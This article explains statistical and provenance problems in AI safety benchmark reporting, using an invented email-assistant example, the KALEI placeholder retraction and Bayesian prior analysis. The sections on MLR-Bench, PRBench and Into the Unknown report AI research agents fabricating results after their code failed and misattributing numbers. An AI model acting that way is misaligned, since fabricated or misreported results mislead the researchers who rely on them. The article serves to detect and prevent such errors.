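# Assumed baselines, single runs and small samples in AI safety benchmarks

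## What a safety benchmark number is made of

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tests that measures how often an AI system behaves unsafely, such as by giving a stranger instructions for a weapon, leaking private data or obeying a malicious command hidden in a web page. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to computer science at large, where engineers use standard tests to compare systems, components and algorithms. Like those tests, most AI benchmarks measure how well a system performs a task. A safety benchmark measures a system's potential to cause harm, so a more capable model can score worse.

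Developers usually report the result as a percentage, next to a comparison figure that readers use to judge whether the result is good or bad. That comparison can mislead for reasons unrelated to the AI system. The comparison figure may be a guess. The testers may have run each test only once, although a language model often responds differently when given the same prompt again. And where a report breaks the result down by type of harm, it may give each type's percentage to a decimal place after only a dozen tests.

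### An invented example

This section's example and its numbers are fictional. A company builds an AI assistant that reads email and carries out tasks for office workers. Before release, the company's safety team writes 96 situations in which the assistant could do harm, 12 in each of eight categories, and tests it once in each situation. The assistant behaves unsafely in 18 of them. The team assumes that the same assistant without its safeguards would behave unsafely 35% of the time. The team's report is headlined "unsafe behaviour nearly halved, from 35% to 18.8%".

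Each of the 96 situations is a test case, meaning one scenario or prompt that the testers give to the system. A run is one attempt by the system at one test case, ending in one graded outcome. The grader, which decides whether that outcome was safe, can be a person, a fixed rule such as a search for forbidden words, or another language model working from written instructions. The AI company Anthropic calls a test case a "task" and a run a "trial", and recommends several trials per task because a model's outputs vary between runs. Other authors call a test case an "item", "question" or "sample".

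The unsafe rate is the share of graded outcomes that the grader marked unsafe. In the example, it is 18 out of 96, or 18.75%. A category is a group of test cases that concern one kind of harm. The baseline is the figure the team compares its result with. In the example, it is the assumed 35% for an unprotected assistant. Other reports may use the score of an older model or of people doing the same work.

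A prior is a statement, made before anyone sees the data, of how plausible each possible value of a rate is. The team wrote down only "35%" for the unprotected assistant's rate, which leaves out how unsure it was. It might instead have written that the rate was probably near a third but could be anywhere from 15% to 60%. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. For 18 unsafe outcomes in 96 runs, standard methods give a range of roughly 12% to 28%.

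The team's report also contains a breakdown by category:

| Category | Test cases | Unsafe outcomes | Rate as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 0.0% |
| B | 12 | 1 | 8.3% |
| C | 12 | 1 | 8.3% |
| D | 12 | 2 | 16.7% |
| E | 12 | 2 | 16.7% |
| F | 12 | 3 | 25.0% |
| G | 12 | 4 | 33.3% |
| H | 12 | 5 | 41.7% |

The team guessed the 35% baseline and never ran the unprotected assistant on the 96 cases. The 46% fall, described as "nearly halved", depends on that guess. If the team had chosen 25%, the same 18 unsafe outcomes would have been a fall of a quarter, and if it had chosen 20%, there would have been almost no fall.

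The 18.8% does come from runs, but only one per test case. A case that ended safely might end unsafely on the next attempt, and the team couldn't tell from its records how often that happens. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of benchmarks that use a language model as the grader, states the general rule that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". The noise floor is the size of difference that chance alone can produce.

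Each category has twelve cases, so its unsafe rate can take only thirteen values, 8.3 percentage points apart. The gap between category H (41.7%) and category G (33.3%) looks clear in the table, but it comes from one outcome in one run. The decimal place comes from the division and carries no information about the assistant. The 0.0% for category A is the riskiest entry to take at face value, because a reader could easily conclude that the assistant never misbehaves in that way, when the team has only seen it behave safely twelve times.

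### Two questions behind one rate

Even with a measured baseline and larger categories, the 18.8% would still be ambiguous. A reader may want to know how the assistant does on these 96 cases, or how it would do on the much larger population of similar cases that the team could have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) formally separates these two targets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. NIST's summary, *New Report*, calls the targets benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set) and generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Both terms refer to accuracy because most benchmarks count correct answers, but the distinction also applies to a count of unsafe outcomes.

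The best estimate can be the same for the fixed set of cases and the wider population, but the estimate for the population is more uncertain. If the team repeated its test on the same 96 cases, the count might come out at 16 or 21, because the assistant does not always respond in the same way. This is the only source of chance in an estimate for the fixed set. An estimate for the wider population also depends on which cases the team wrote, and another team following the same brief would have written a different 96, some of them harder.

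Suppose each test case has its own chance p of producing an unsafe outcome on any given run. Let w be the average of p(1 − p) over the cases, which measures how unpredictable a single case's outcome is, and let b be the variance of p across cases. With n cases and one run each, the observed rate has variance w/n around the true rate for that fixed set of cases, and (w + b)/n around the true rate for the wider population. The interval for the wider population is therefore wider whenever p differs between cases, and otherwise the same width.

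At one extreme, 18 of the 96 cases produce an unsafe outcome every time and the other 78 never do. Then w is zero, so the rate on the fixed set is exactly 18.75%, with no need for an interval. The rate for the wider population is still uncertain, because a new batch of 96 might contain 12 such cases, or 25. At the other extreme, every case has the same 18.75% chance of an unsafe outcome, so b is zero and the two intervals are the same. The team ran each case only once, so its 18 unsafe outcomes could have come from either situation.

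In both situations, w and b add up to the same total. This explains a point NIST makes about the most common formula for an interval, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of cases. The formula is valid for the wider population, but it gives too wide an interval for the fixed set. The range of 12% to 28% is therefore an interval for the wider population of cases like the team's 96.

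Real benchmarks fall between the extremes, and two tests with the same average can fall in different places. When the NIST researchers evaluated 22 language models, a subset of the models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. One task used word problems about small tables of data, and the other asked whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on a given table problem than on a given argument, but their performance varied more between table problems than between arguments. The choice of problems therefore matters more for the table task, which can't be seen from the 83% average.

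Zhou, Wen and Choi (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems under two prompts, with five runs each, for 15,840 graded runs. When they pooled all the runs and treated each one as an independent draw, the interval for performance on new problems was about two times too narrow, because five runs on one problem give less information than runs on five problems. The interval for performance on the same 99 problems was about two times too wide, because this method counts stable differences in difficulty as noise. With intervals that accounted for the grouping of runs by problem, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate. These results come from one coding benchmark at one setting of the models' randomness, so the factor of two may not hold for a safety benchmark, though the reasons for the error would still apply.

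The right target depends on the claim. If the 96 cases were a list of past incidents that the company had promised to fix, it would be natural to report the rate on that fixed set. But the invented headline is about "unsafe behaviour" without restriction, so it needs an estimate for the wider population, with the wider interval. The choice of target can change the conclusion. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions but not on the wider population.

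The wider interval also assumes that the cases resemble a random draw from the population, an assumption that benchmarks seldom meet. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their cases. Benchmarks more often used handwritten cases or existing material, and 12.3% relied solely on readily available datasets. An interval accounts for chance in which cases are drawn. If the safety team overlooked some common way of tricking the assistant and left it out of all 96 cases, the interval would be no wider.

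### How often benchmark papers report uncertainty

Bean and colleagues also counted how many benchmark papers use statistics to compare results. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024, for keywords. A language model screened the 2,189 matches, and 29 expert reviewers then selected and read the final 445. Of these, 16.0% used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to compare results. That figure is fairer to read as "about one in six", because on the 46 articles that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

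Anand gives a more recent and more favourable count, for papers from 2024 to 2026 that use a language model as the grader. Between 46% and 67% of them reported uncertainty. The difference from one in six is probably partly due to the different selection of papers and to a looser criterion, which a printed standard deviation is enough to meet. But fewer than one paper in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once, so a reader of the rest cannot tell whether they relied on a single run, as the invented report did. Anand was the study's only author, and language models did most of the coding of the papers, with a human check.

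Both counts cover benchmarks of every kind. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, defining safety broadly to include fairness, privacy and resistance to deliberate attack. They searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" alongside terms such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), then checked the abstracts by hand. Two authors first coded ten benchmarks to settle definitions. The whole team then divided the coding, and a second author checked each assignment. The team found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure.

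Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) relied on binary outcome proportions as their main or only metric: biased or unbiased, attack succeeded or failed, harmful or harmless. The invented 18.8% is a proportion of this kind. These proportions ignore severity, so an assistant that is rude in 18 cases gets the same score as one that sends money to a fraudster in 18. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished levels of severity. A proportion is otherwise a respectable statistic, and it is among the easiest to put an interval on, which makes leaving the interval out harder to excuse. Yet Yu and colleagues report that safety benchmarks typically give point estimates, with no interval. They don't give a percentage for "typically", but they count 198 benchmarks (94%) that acknowledge uncertainty somewhere, mostly in a disclaimer.

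Benchmark designers who go beyond a disclaimer mostly check the grader. Yu and colleagues look most closely at AIR 2024, a benchmark built on government regulations and company policies. Its designers compared their language-model grader with human judgements and found an agreement of 0.86, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then reported refusal rates, such as 89%, without any interval. The agreement score is evidence that the grader is reliable, but it doesn't show how much the 89% would change with another set of prompts.

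Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends, and their method does not justify a more precise reading. Coding until nothing new appears is a good way to discover which practices exist, but it does not produce a random sample for estimating how common each one is, so the 79% is best read as "most".

They recommend writing "observed frequency", "empirical rate" or "sample proportion" where papers now use "probability". They would reserve "probability" for calibrated estimates, for example those adjusted for how often each kind of request occurs in real use. In safety engineering, a probability of failure accounts for uncertainty, changes in the environment and the way one failure can cause another. The invented team can truthfully report an observed frequency of 18 unsafe outcomes in 96 runs. If it wrote that the assistant has an 18.8% probability of behaving unsafely, it would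 be making a claim about ordinary office use, where most emails contain no trap.

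## Finding out where each number came from

A reader who doubts the 18.8% in the invented report can ask the safety team for the record of its 96 runs and count the unsafe outcomes. The assumed 35% has no such record. The headline prints both figures in the same way, so nothing on the page shows which was counted and which was assumed. An interval or a significance test can't fix this afterwards, because both are calculated from the numbers in the table regardless of where they came from.

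### Tracing a number back to its runs

Some numbers in a report are calculated from others. The 46% fall, for example, is (35 − 18.75) / 35, so tracing it means tracing the 35% and the 18.75%. For every other number, an auditor (anyone checking the report, inside or outside the team) needs to know which runs produced it.

A good source for a reported rate is a file with one line per run, giving the test case, the exact version of the system, the date, the system's full response and the grader's verdict. For the 18.75%, the file should have 96 lines, 18 of them with an unsafe verdict. The auditor should count both instead of trusting a total in a summary file. If there are only 93 lines, three runs are missing and the printed rate has the wrong denominator. The version matters as much as the count, because a project folder often holds results for several versions of a system, and a rate can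 easily come from the wrong one.

It also helps to read some of the responses, because they are much better evidence that somebody ran the assistant than a results file is. A file with the entry "unsafe rate: 0.1875" shows only that a program wrote that number. The program may have calculated it from graded responses, generated it at random, or printed a constant that someone typed into the code.

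The team might trace the 35% from the headline to a line in a planning document and find no earlier source. The missing source is also a finding, and the team can record it with a label.

### Six provenance labels

A provenance label is a mark beside a number that tells the reader how the number came about. Six labels cover most of what a benchmark report contains:

| Label | How the number came about | What the team should be able to show |
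|---|---|---|
| Measured here | The team computed it from its own recorded runs of the named system on the named test cases | The file of runs |
| Copied | The team took it from another paper | The paper, and the model version and test cases behind the figure |
| Estimated by experts | People with relevant knowledge gave a figure when asked | Who they were, the question and each answer |
| Assumed | The team chose it from judgement, literature or convenience | The reason for the choice and the range the team thought plausible |
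| Simulated | A program drew outcomes from assumed rates | The program and the assumed rates |
| Placeholder | A default value stands where a measurement should be | Nothing, so the number should come out of the report |

Simulated figures are the easiest to mistake for measurements. Suppose the team had written a program that generated 96 random results, each with a 35% chance of being "unsafe", and 34 came out unsafe. They would have a file with 96 lines, a rate of 35.4% and an interval, but all of this would come from the 35% the team typed in, so the file would contain no information about the assistant. Simulation is useful for other purposes, such as working out how many test cases a study needs.

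A number calculated from other numbers should carry the weakest label among its inputs. The 46% fall is calculated from one measured figure and one assumed figure, so it should be labelled as assumed, no matter how carefully the team counted the 18 unsafe outcomes.

Earth scientists have a similar problem, because simulations, satellite readings and blends of models with observations all load into a computer as grids of numbers that look the same. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each dataset carry a label stating what kind of data it is and what it can validly be compared with. The paper describes an automated pipeline that subtracted a baseline from a model's future climate and interpreted the difference as climate change. The baseline blended another model with real observations, so the difference also contained the first model's own bias.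 The standard method is to subtract the same model's simulation of the past. Both datasets were correct, and only a later review caught the mistake. The invented headline makes a similar mistake by subtracting a measured rate from a different kind of figure.

### The KALEI retraction

In April 2026, a preprint reported a placeholder value as a finding. The preprint, dated 9 April, came from KALEI, a project that scores language models and people on how they make decisions in games. Its abstract claimed that humans and AI systems share a "universal failure on conflict", meaning that neither could "defect", or put their own interest first, when that was the rational choice. The evidence was that every model and every person had scored exactly 0.150 on the conflict dimension, but 0.150 was the placeholder. Videnov, the paper's author, withdrew the claim a day later, as explained in *I Found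 a Bug in My Own Paper* (2026).

Videnov had been using Claude, Anthropic's language model, to look through the project's database for other patterns. It pulled up 42 conflict sessions, in which 11 different AI architectures had played six different dilemma games. All 42 scored exactly 0.150. Videnov searched the scoring program for "0.15" and found it at line 296. The program looked up a scoring function for each dimension and returned 0.15 if there was none. Nine dimensions had a scoring function, but nobody had written one for conflict. Videnov presumes that the default dated from an early prototype.

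The models had actually played the games, and the database held their choices. An auditor who checked only that the runs existed, or that 0.150 was in the database, would have found no problem. The error would have come out only when the auditor tried to recompute the score from the recorded choices and found no formula for it.

The placeholder also counted toward each model's overall score, with the same default weight as a real measurement. It lowered the scores of 14 model profiles by roughly 3 to 4 points each, when the leading model had 57.52. After the correction, GPT-5.4 rose from 50.75 to 54.33, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 50.21 to 53.73 and Qwen 3.5 122B from 49.42 to 52.87. Each of these three losses is one eleventh of the difference between the corrected score and 15, as expected if conflict carried one eleventh of the total weight. The placeholder therefore lowered the better models'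 scores slightly more.

The larger distortion was in the ranking. The top run of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model, happened to skip the conflict games, so it lost no points. Its published lead over GPT-5.4 was 6.8 points, but more than half of that came from a missing function, and the corrected lead was 3.2 points.

Videnov removed conflict from the overall score and rescored the 14 model profiles and 14 human ones. (The retraction gives the number of people behind the original claim as 11 and doesn't explain the difference.) This meant setting the conflict dimension's weight to zero and changing a line of code that treated a zero weight as if no weight had been set. The correction would also have put a model with a single profiling run in first place by 0.1 points, so the leaderboard now ranks only models with at least two runs.

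The retraction is the only account of the case, and its author had a strong incentive to understate the error. But it identifies the file and line where the error occurred and the change that fixed it, and the explanation fits the published numbers. According to Videnov, the false claim had already appeared in the paper's abstract, discussion and conclusion, and in three blog posts.

### Numbers from automated research agents

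KALEI's placeholder was a human oversight. Research teams now also give experiments to AI agents, in which a language model writes code, runs it and drafts the report. If an agent can't get an experiment to work, it can make up the missing numbers.

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results "in 80% of the cases", but the abstract gives no denominator. The benchmark has 201 research tasks, drawn from workshops at machine learning conferences. For the experiments, the researchers chose ten tasks by hand and gave them to one agent, Claude Code, running on a model from early 2025. The 80% comes from eight of these ten tasks, where the reported results were based on synthesized or placeholder data. A standard 95% interval for eight out of ten runs from about 44% to 97%, and the ten tasks were not a random sample.

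A language model with access to the agent's code and logs flagged the eight cases. Human reviewers, who mainly read the finished papers, caught fewer, though they noticed implausible values. One objected that random sampling should score close to 0.5 and that the paper's 0.65 "seems fabricated". In a further comparison, people checked what two language models had flagged and again found faked results in more than half of the ten tasks for each of two agents. They saw the models' evidence before deciding, so this was a weaker check than an independent reading.

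The logs show that the agent's code crashed or lacked a software component. Instead of reporting the failure, the agent produced the numbers by writing code that generated plausible results, even when its instructions explicitly forbade fabrication. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to prioritize output that looked complete, but they did not test this.

Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found the same sequence in physics with *PRBench*. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must write code from scratch to reproduce the numerical results of a published paper. They tested six combinations of agent software and language model, with three runs per task. The best combination scored 92% for delivering everything the task required but only 21% for the accuracy of its data.

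In the fabricated cases, the agent first wrote a reasonable simulation, which then crashed, failed to settle on an answer or ran too slowly. Instead of looking for the cause, the agent filled the output files using a simplified formula, typed-in values or a hand-fitted curve. The files had the right format, so the fabrication was hard to see from them alone. In one task, a simulation of interacting quantum particles, the agent's program contained most of the standard algorithm, but the scripts that drew the figures used exponential curves with typed-in decay constants instead of the program's output. Several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. Qiu and colleagues saw this pattern in "several tasks" but give no count, so their study doesn't show how often fabrication happens.

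*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that an unsupported number is more often a real one in the wrong place than a fabricated one. It re-examined the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers on 15 open research problems. A language model had judged each of the 135 submissions four times, and only 21 passed its integrity check. The failures were mostly mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. Submissions failed 52% of the checks on whether the paper described the code correctly and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, but only 1% of those for hard-coded values.

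Two of the researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The other 211 divided as follows:

| What the labellers found | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The agent's files give this value for the result the paper describes | 158 |
| The value is in the files but belongs to another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| The value is not in the files | 6 |

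Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed. After the researchers adjusted for how they had drawn the sample, the share was 81%. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported the baseline's score as the new method's. A third gave a "multiplier" of 1.57 that appeared in the files only as a time of 1.57 seconds. The other six numbers were missing from the files but not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a number without saving it or quoted it from earlier literature.

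The two labellers independently judged the same 48 numbers and agreed on 94%, but both belonged to the research team. When one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers, a quarter of the labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the study may understate misattribution.

This result is consistent with the two earlier studies because it measures something different. An invented number counts as traceable if an agent types it into a script that saves it to a results file under the right name. The PRBench agent's exponential curves could have passed this way. The 1% failure rate for hard-coded values suggests that this was rare in *Into the Unknown*, but that figure relies on one judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different language model regrade 30 submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed six. The agents in *Into the Unknown* were also about a year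 newer than those in MLR-Bench, so the studies can't show which error is more common in general.

Searching a project's files for a printed number is an unreliable way to check where it came from, because a large project contains so many numbers that almost any value will turn up somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this test accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. When they changed the last digit of a number to make it wrong, the altered value still matched something in the files 88% of the time.

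Their own checking program also compares the words around a number in the paper with the names attached to that number in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable. But it left most numbers uncertified, and in the final test 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers were also traceable. A failed trace is therefore a reason to ask the team where a number came from, but only weak evidence that anyone made it up.

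### Checks that need no access to the code

People outside a project can seldom trace a reported number to the runs that produced it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Readers can still check some things using the published report.

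**Identical values across different systems.** KALEI's 42 equal scores are the extreme case. A match is more suspicious when the score can take many values. In the invented report, categories B and C both have a rate of 8.3%, which is unremarkable because only thirteen values are possible. If two assistants each had a 20% chance of an unsafe outcome on each of 12 cases, they would get the same count about one time in five. Five such assistants would all get the same count about three times in a thousand. Matches at 0% or 100% mean less, because an easy test can put every system at the same end of the scale. A shared value in the middle of a fine scale, such as 0.150, is much harder to explain.

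**Baselines with no date or model version.** A baseline described only as "unprotected assistant, 35%" may have been assumed rather than measured, because someone who ran the system would know which version they used and when. The description also omits the number of cases and the grader. Authors also leave out such details when reporting real measurements, so the omission doesn't prove that the figure was assumed. A team that measured its baseline can supply the details quickly if asked.

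With 12 cases and one run each, a rate must be a multiple of about 8.33%. We can test a printed rate by multiplying it by the number of outcomes and checking whether the whole number on either side gives the same rate after rounding. For 37%, 0.37 × 12 = 4.44. Four unsafe outcomes give 33.3% and five give 41.7%, so the 37% did not come from one run on each of 12 cases.

Psychologists know this check as the GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe it as a test that flags averages that are impossible given the sample size. If 12 people each give a rating in whole points, their total is a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of one twelfth. An unsafe rate is the same kind of average, one that counts each unsafe outcome as 1 and each safe one as 0.

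An impossible fraction may have an innocent explanation. If the team ran each of the 12 cases five times, there would be 60 outcomes, and 22 unsafe ones would give 36.7%, which rounds to 37%. The score may also give partial credit or weight some cases more than others. Dropped cases can't explain this figure, because with ordinary rounding it takes at least 19 outcomes (seven of them unsafe) to get 37%. Repeated runs, partial credit or weighting would each mean that the report's description of its method was incomplete.

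The check misses many guesses. With 12 outcomes, only 13 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 are possible, so most guesses would fail. But 25%, 50% and 75% would pass, and people often guess round figures like these. With 96 outcomes, 97 of the 101 are possible. The invented team's assumed 35% passes, because 34 unsafe outcomes in 96 would be 35.4%. An extra decimal place makes a number easier to check. If the team had printed its guess as "35.0%", it would have failed, because no count out of 96 gives that figure.

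Simulated figures always pass the GRIM test if the program draws whole-number outcomes for the right number of cases. Misattributed figures usually pass too, because they are real results from another experiment. The test can therefore rule out a claimed method, but a pass is no evidence that anyone ran the system.

### Code that stops when data are missing

When KALEI's scoring program found no scoring function for conflict, it could have stopped with an error message naming the missing function, and Videnov would have learned of the problem at the first session. It could also have recorded the score as missing and marked every overall score that depended on it as incomplete. Either would have been better than using a default value. Programmers often add defaults so that one gap does not halt a long job, but this is a bad choice in a benchmark because the default looks like a result.

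The most dangerous default in a safety benchmark is to mark a run as safe. Suppose that six of the invented team's 96 runs had crashed before the assistant did anything, and that the grading program marked every run without a harmful action as safe. The report would still give 18 harmful runs out of 96, or 18.8%, though the rate among the 90 finished runs was 20%. If half the runs had crashed, the reported rate would have been half the rate among finished runs. Crashed runs need their own outcome code, and the report should state how many there were.

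A team can test its grading program before the real runs by feeding it invented responses whose correct grades are known. Flagrantly harmful responses should score 100% unsafe and plain refusals 0%, so a program that returns the same result for every response will fail at least one of the two tests.

To prevent misattribution, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend having a program insert values into a report directly from results files, with a descriptive name for each value, so that nobody retypes them. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they observed, though they did not try it. The same program could print each number's provenance label beside it in the final table.

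KALEI's leaderboard already drew its scores from a database and still showed the placeholder to every reader, so generating tables automatically is not enough. The program that builds the table also has to reject any number labelled "measured here" that it cannot recompute from a file of runs. In the invented report, such a program would have filled in the 18.8% and marked the baseline "not measured" until somebody ran the unprotected assistant or labelled the 35% as an assumption.

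## Comparing a measured rate with an assumed baseline

Because the invented safety team's 35% baseline is an assumption, its confidence that the safeguards work depends on how much it claims to know about the unprotected assistant. The same 18 unsafe outcomes in 96 runs can make the team nearly certain that the safeguards helped, or leave real doubt about whether they helped at all.

### Constant, measurement or prior

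The headline treats the 35% as a known constant. The 95% interval for the assistant with its safeguards runs from about 12% to 28%, so 35% lies well outside it. If the assistant's true rate were 35%, fewer than one in a thousand sets of 96 runs would produce 18 or fewer unsafe outcomes. This calculation is right when the comparison figure is a limit that somebody set, such as a company rule against releasing any assistant that behaves unsafely more than 35% of the time, because such a limit has no uncertainty. The rate at which a particular piece of software misbehaves is uncertain unless someone has run it a very large number of times.

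Suppose instead that the team runs the unprotected assistant on the same 96 cases and counts 34 unsafe outcomes, or 35.4%. The gap is now 16.7 percentage points, and both rates contribute chance error to it. The typical size of the chance error in a rate p from n runs is its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.0 points for the protected assistant and 4.9 for the unprotected one. Errors from independent runs combine as √(4.0² + 4.9²) = 6.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 12 points either side of the gap, or roughly 4 to 29 points. (Both versions faced the same cases, so a paired comparison would usually give a narrower interval.) The team could now say with some confidence that the safeguards help, but it would be much less sure how much. The counts are consistent with a relative fall in unsafe outcomes of anywhere from 13% to 68%, and "nearly halved" is near the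 middle of that range.

The team has no such runs. It had only a guess before release, and a guess is best stated as a prior. For a rate, statisticians usually use a beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of imaginary cases. Beta(7, 13) represents roughly what someone would know after seeing 7 unsafe and 13 safe outcomes. Its average is 7/20, or 35%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 16% and 57%. That is close to the range of 15% to 60% that the team might have written down at the start.

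After x unsafe and y safe outcomes, a starting distribution of Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + x, b + y). For the protected assistant, the team can start with Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, and reach Beta(19, 79) after its 96 runs. The unprotected assistant stays at Beta(7, 13) because nobody ran it. Comparing the two distributions gives a probability of about 92% that the unprotected assistant has the higher unsafe rate.

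| Treatment of the baseline | Gap in points | 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Known constant, 35% | 16 | 7 to 23 |
| Measured, 34 of 96 | 17 | 4 to 29 |
| Prior, Beta(7, 13) | 16 | −5 to 38 |

The gap is almost the same size across the rows. With the prior, however, the range includes zero, so even the direction of the gap is uncertain, although it probably favours the safeguards.

The rows are closely related, because a known constant is equivalent to a prior with an unlimited number of imaginary cases. If the team had written Beta(70, 130), the average would still be 35%, but the plausible range would shrink to about 29% to 42%, and the chance that the unprotected assistant is the better one would fall well below 1%. The team would have gained this confidence by multiplying its imaginary cases by ten, without running any more tests. It therefore needs to justify the number of imaginary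 cases as much as the 35%, and it can't do so with a planning document that contains only "35%".

### What a simulation adds

A simulation can't provide evidence for the 35% rate, because its output only reflects the rate someone chose as the input, but it can make the figure look very precise. With 10,000 draws at 35%, the 95% interval is about one percentage point either way. A million draws would narrow that to a tenth of a point.

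The simulated figure becomes a problem when it is used in a comparison. Comparing the measured 18.75% with 10,000 simulated outcomes gives a gap of 16 percentage points, plus or minus 8. With 96 real runs of the unprotected assistant as the baseline, the margin of error was 12 points. A reader who judged the two comparisons by their precision would prefer the one with the assumed baseline.

Most proper uses of simulation come before the real runs, such as planning how many cases to write. If the true rates were 35% and 18.75%, a study with 96 cases per version would find a gap whose 95% interval excludes zero about three times in four. With about 150 cases per version, it would do so nine times in ten. But if the unprotected rate were 25% instead of 35%, a study with 96 cases per version would find such a gap less than one time in five. The team could have learned this way, before writing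 any cases, that its design would work only if its guess was roughly right.

Drug regulators use simulation in a similar way. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) covers Bayesian trials, which combine a prior with the data. It describes how a company, before running the real trial, simulates many trials in which the drug does nothing and others in which it works. The company then counts how often its planned analysis would declare success. The FDA wants these simulations to cover the plausible range of assumptions, including the background rate of the outcome, which is the equivalent of the 35%.

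Simulated data can also test the analysis, because the team knows the true rate, which it never does with real data. The team can generate outcomes at a rate of 35% and check that its program reports about 35%. To check a method for calculating 95% intervals, it can simulate thousands of small studies at one rate and count how often the interval contains that rate.

A simulation can also draw the baseline from Beta(7, 13) instead of fixing it at 35%. This is a legitimate way to do the arithmetic, and many Bayesian analyses depend on it. The draws would reproduce the range of −5 to 38 points. More draws would calculate that range more exactly but would not narrow it, because its width comes from the prior.

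### A prior inside a reported rate

A prior can be hidden in a figure that readers take for a measurement, whereas a baseline at least has its own line in a report. Suppose all 12 outcomes in category A were safe, but the team dislikes printing 0.0% and decides to combine each category's count with a Beta(7, 13) prior. The posterior for category A is Beta(7, 25), which has a mean of 7/32, so the report now gives the category an unsafe rate of 22%.

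That figure comes from 32 effective cases, but 20 of those are imaginary, including all seven with unsafe outcomes. The range given with it, about 10% to 37%, excludes lower rates even though the assistant never misbehaved in this category's 12 real cases. The team added the same 20 imaginary cases to each of the eight categories, so the adjusted rates are based on 160 imaginary cases and 96 real ones. This raises the average rate from the measured 18.75% to 29%.

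In this example, the prior makes the assistant look worse than its results do. A team that expected its safeguards to work might have chosen Beta(1, 19) instead, which has an average of 5%. Under that prior, the 41.7% for category H, the worst in the report, would appear as 18.8%.

Bayesian statisticians make a good case for allowing priors in safety reports. Reporting a failure rate of 0.0% after twelve safe runs suggests that the assistant never fails, which few people who have worked with language models would believe. Every analysis rests on assumptions, and a prior at least lets others inspect one of them. Ignoring good evidence from before a study also wastes information. The FDA gives the example of Rebyota, a gut-microbe treatment that prevents a dangerous bowel infection from returning. The main analysis of its final trial formally included data from an earlier trial, and the agency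 approved the treatment in 2022.

The reply justifies using a prior, but a report should still show the prior, the data and the combined estimate separately. Category A's entry would list an observed result of 0 of 12, a prior of 35% worth 20 cases, and a combined estimate of 22%. The FDA similarly asks drug companies to describe the prior, give the evidence behind it, and measure its influence. One measure it suggests is the effective sample size, which is the number of patients whose data would carry as much information as the prior. For a beta prior, this is the number of imaginary cases.

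The FDA also asks companies to repeat the analysis under other reasonable priors, including ones that lean less on outside information. For the best and worst of the invented categories, that looks like this:

| Prior | Average of the prior | Imaginary cases | Category A (0 of 12) | Category H (5 of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2 | 7% | 43% |
| Beta(3.5, 6.5) | 35% | 10 | 16% | 39% |
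| Beta(7, 13) | 35% | 20 | 22% | 38% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 20 | 3% | 19% |

Category A's estimate ranges from 3% to 22% depending on the prior, so the twelve runs provide very little information about its rate. Category H's estimate is about 40% unless the prior strongly favors a low rate. Showing the estimates under each prior is more informative than reporting any one of them, and requires only one small table.

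A further check compares the prior with the data before combining them. Under Beta(7, 13), twelve safe outcomes in a row have about a 2% chance, which would normally suggest that the prior doesn't suit category A. But this evidence is weaker because category A has the lowest rate of the eight categories. If all eight followed this prior independently, at least one would have no unsafe outcomes about 14% of the time. The FDA calls a clear mismatch between the prior and the data "prior-data conflict", and wants companies to explore its effects when they design a trial and assess it again in the final report.

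### Borrowing a baseline from earlier results

A prior for a baseline is more convincing when it comes from real runs of something similar. Clinical researchers have long faced this problem with historical controls, patients from earlier studies who stand in for an untreated group in a new one. Historical controls are cheap, but they can mislead if the patients, their care or the way doctors record the outcome has changed since the earlier studies.

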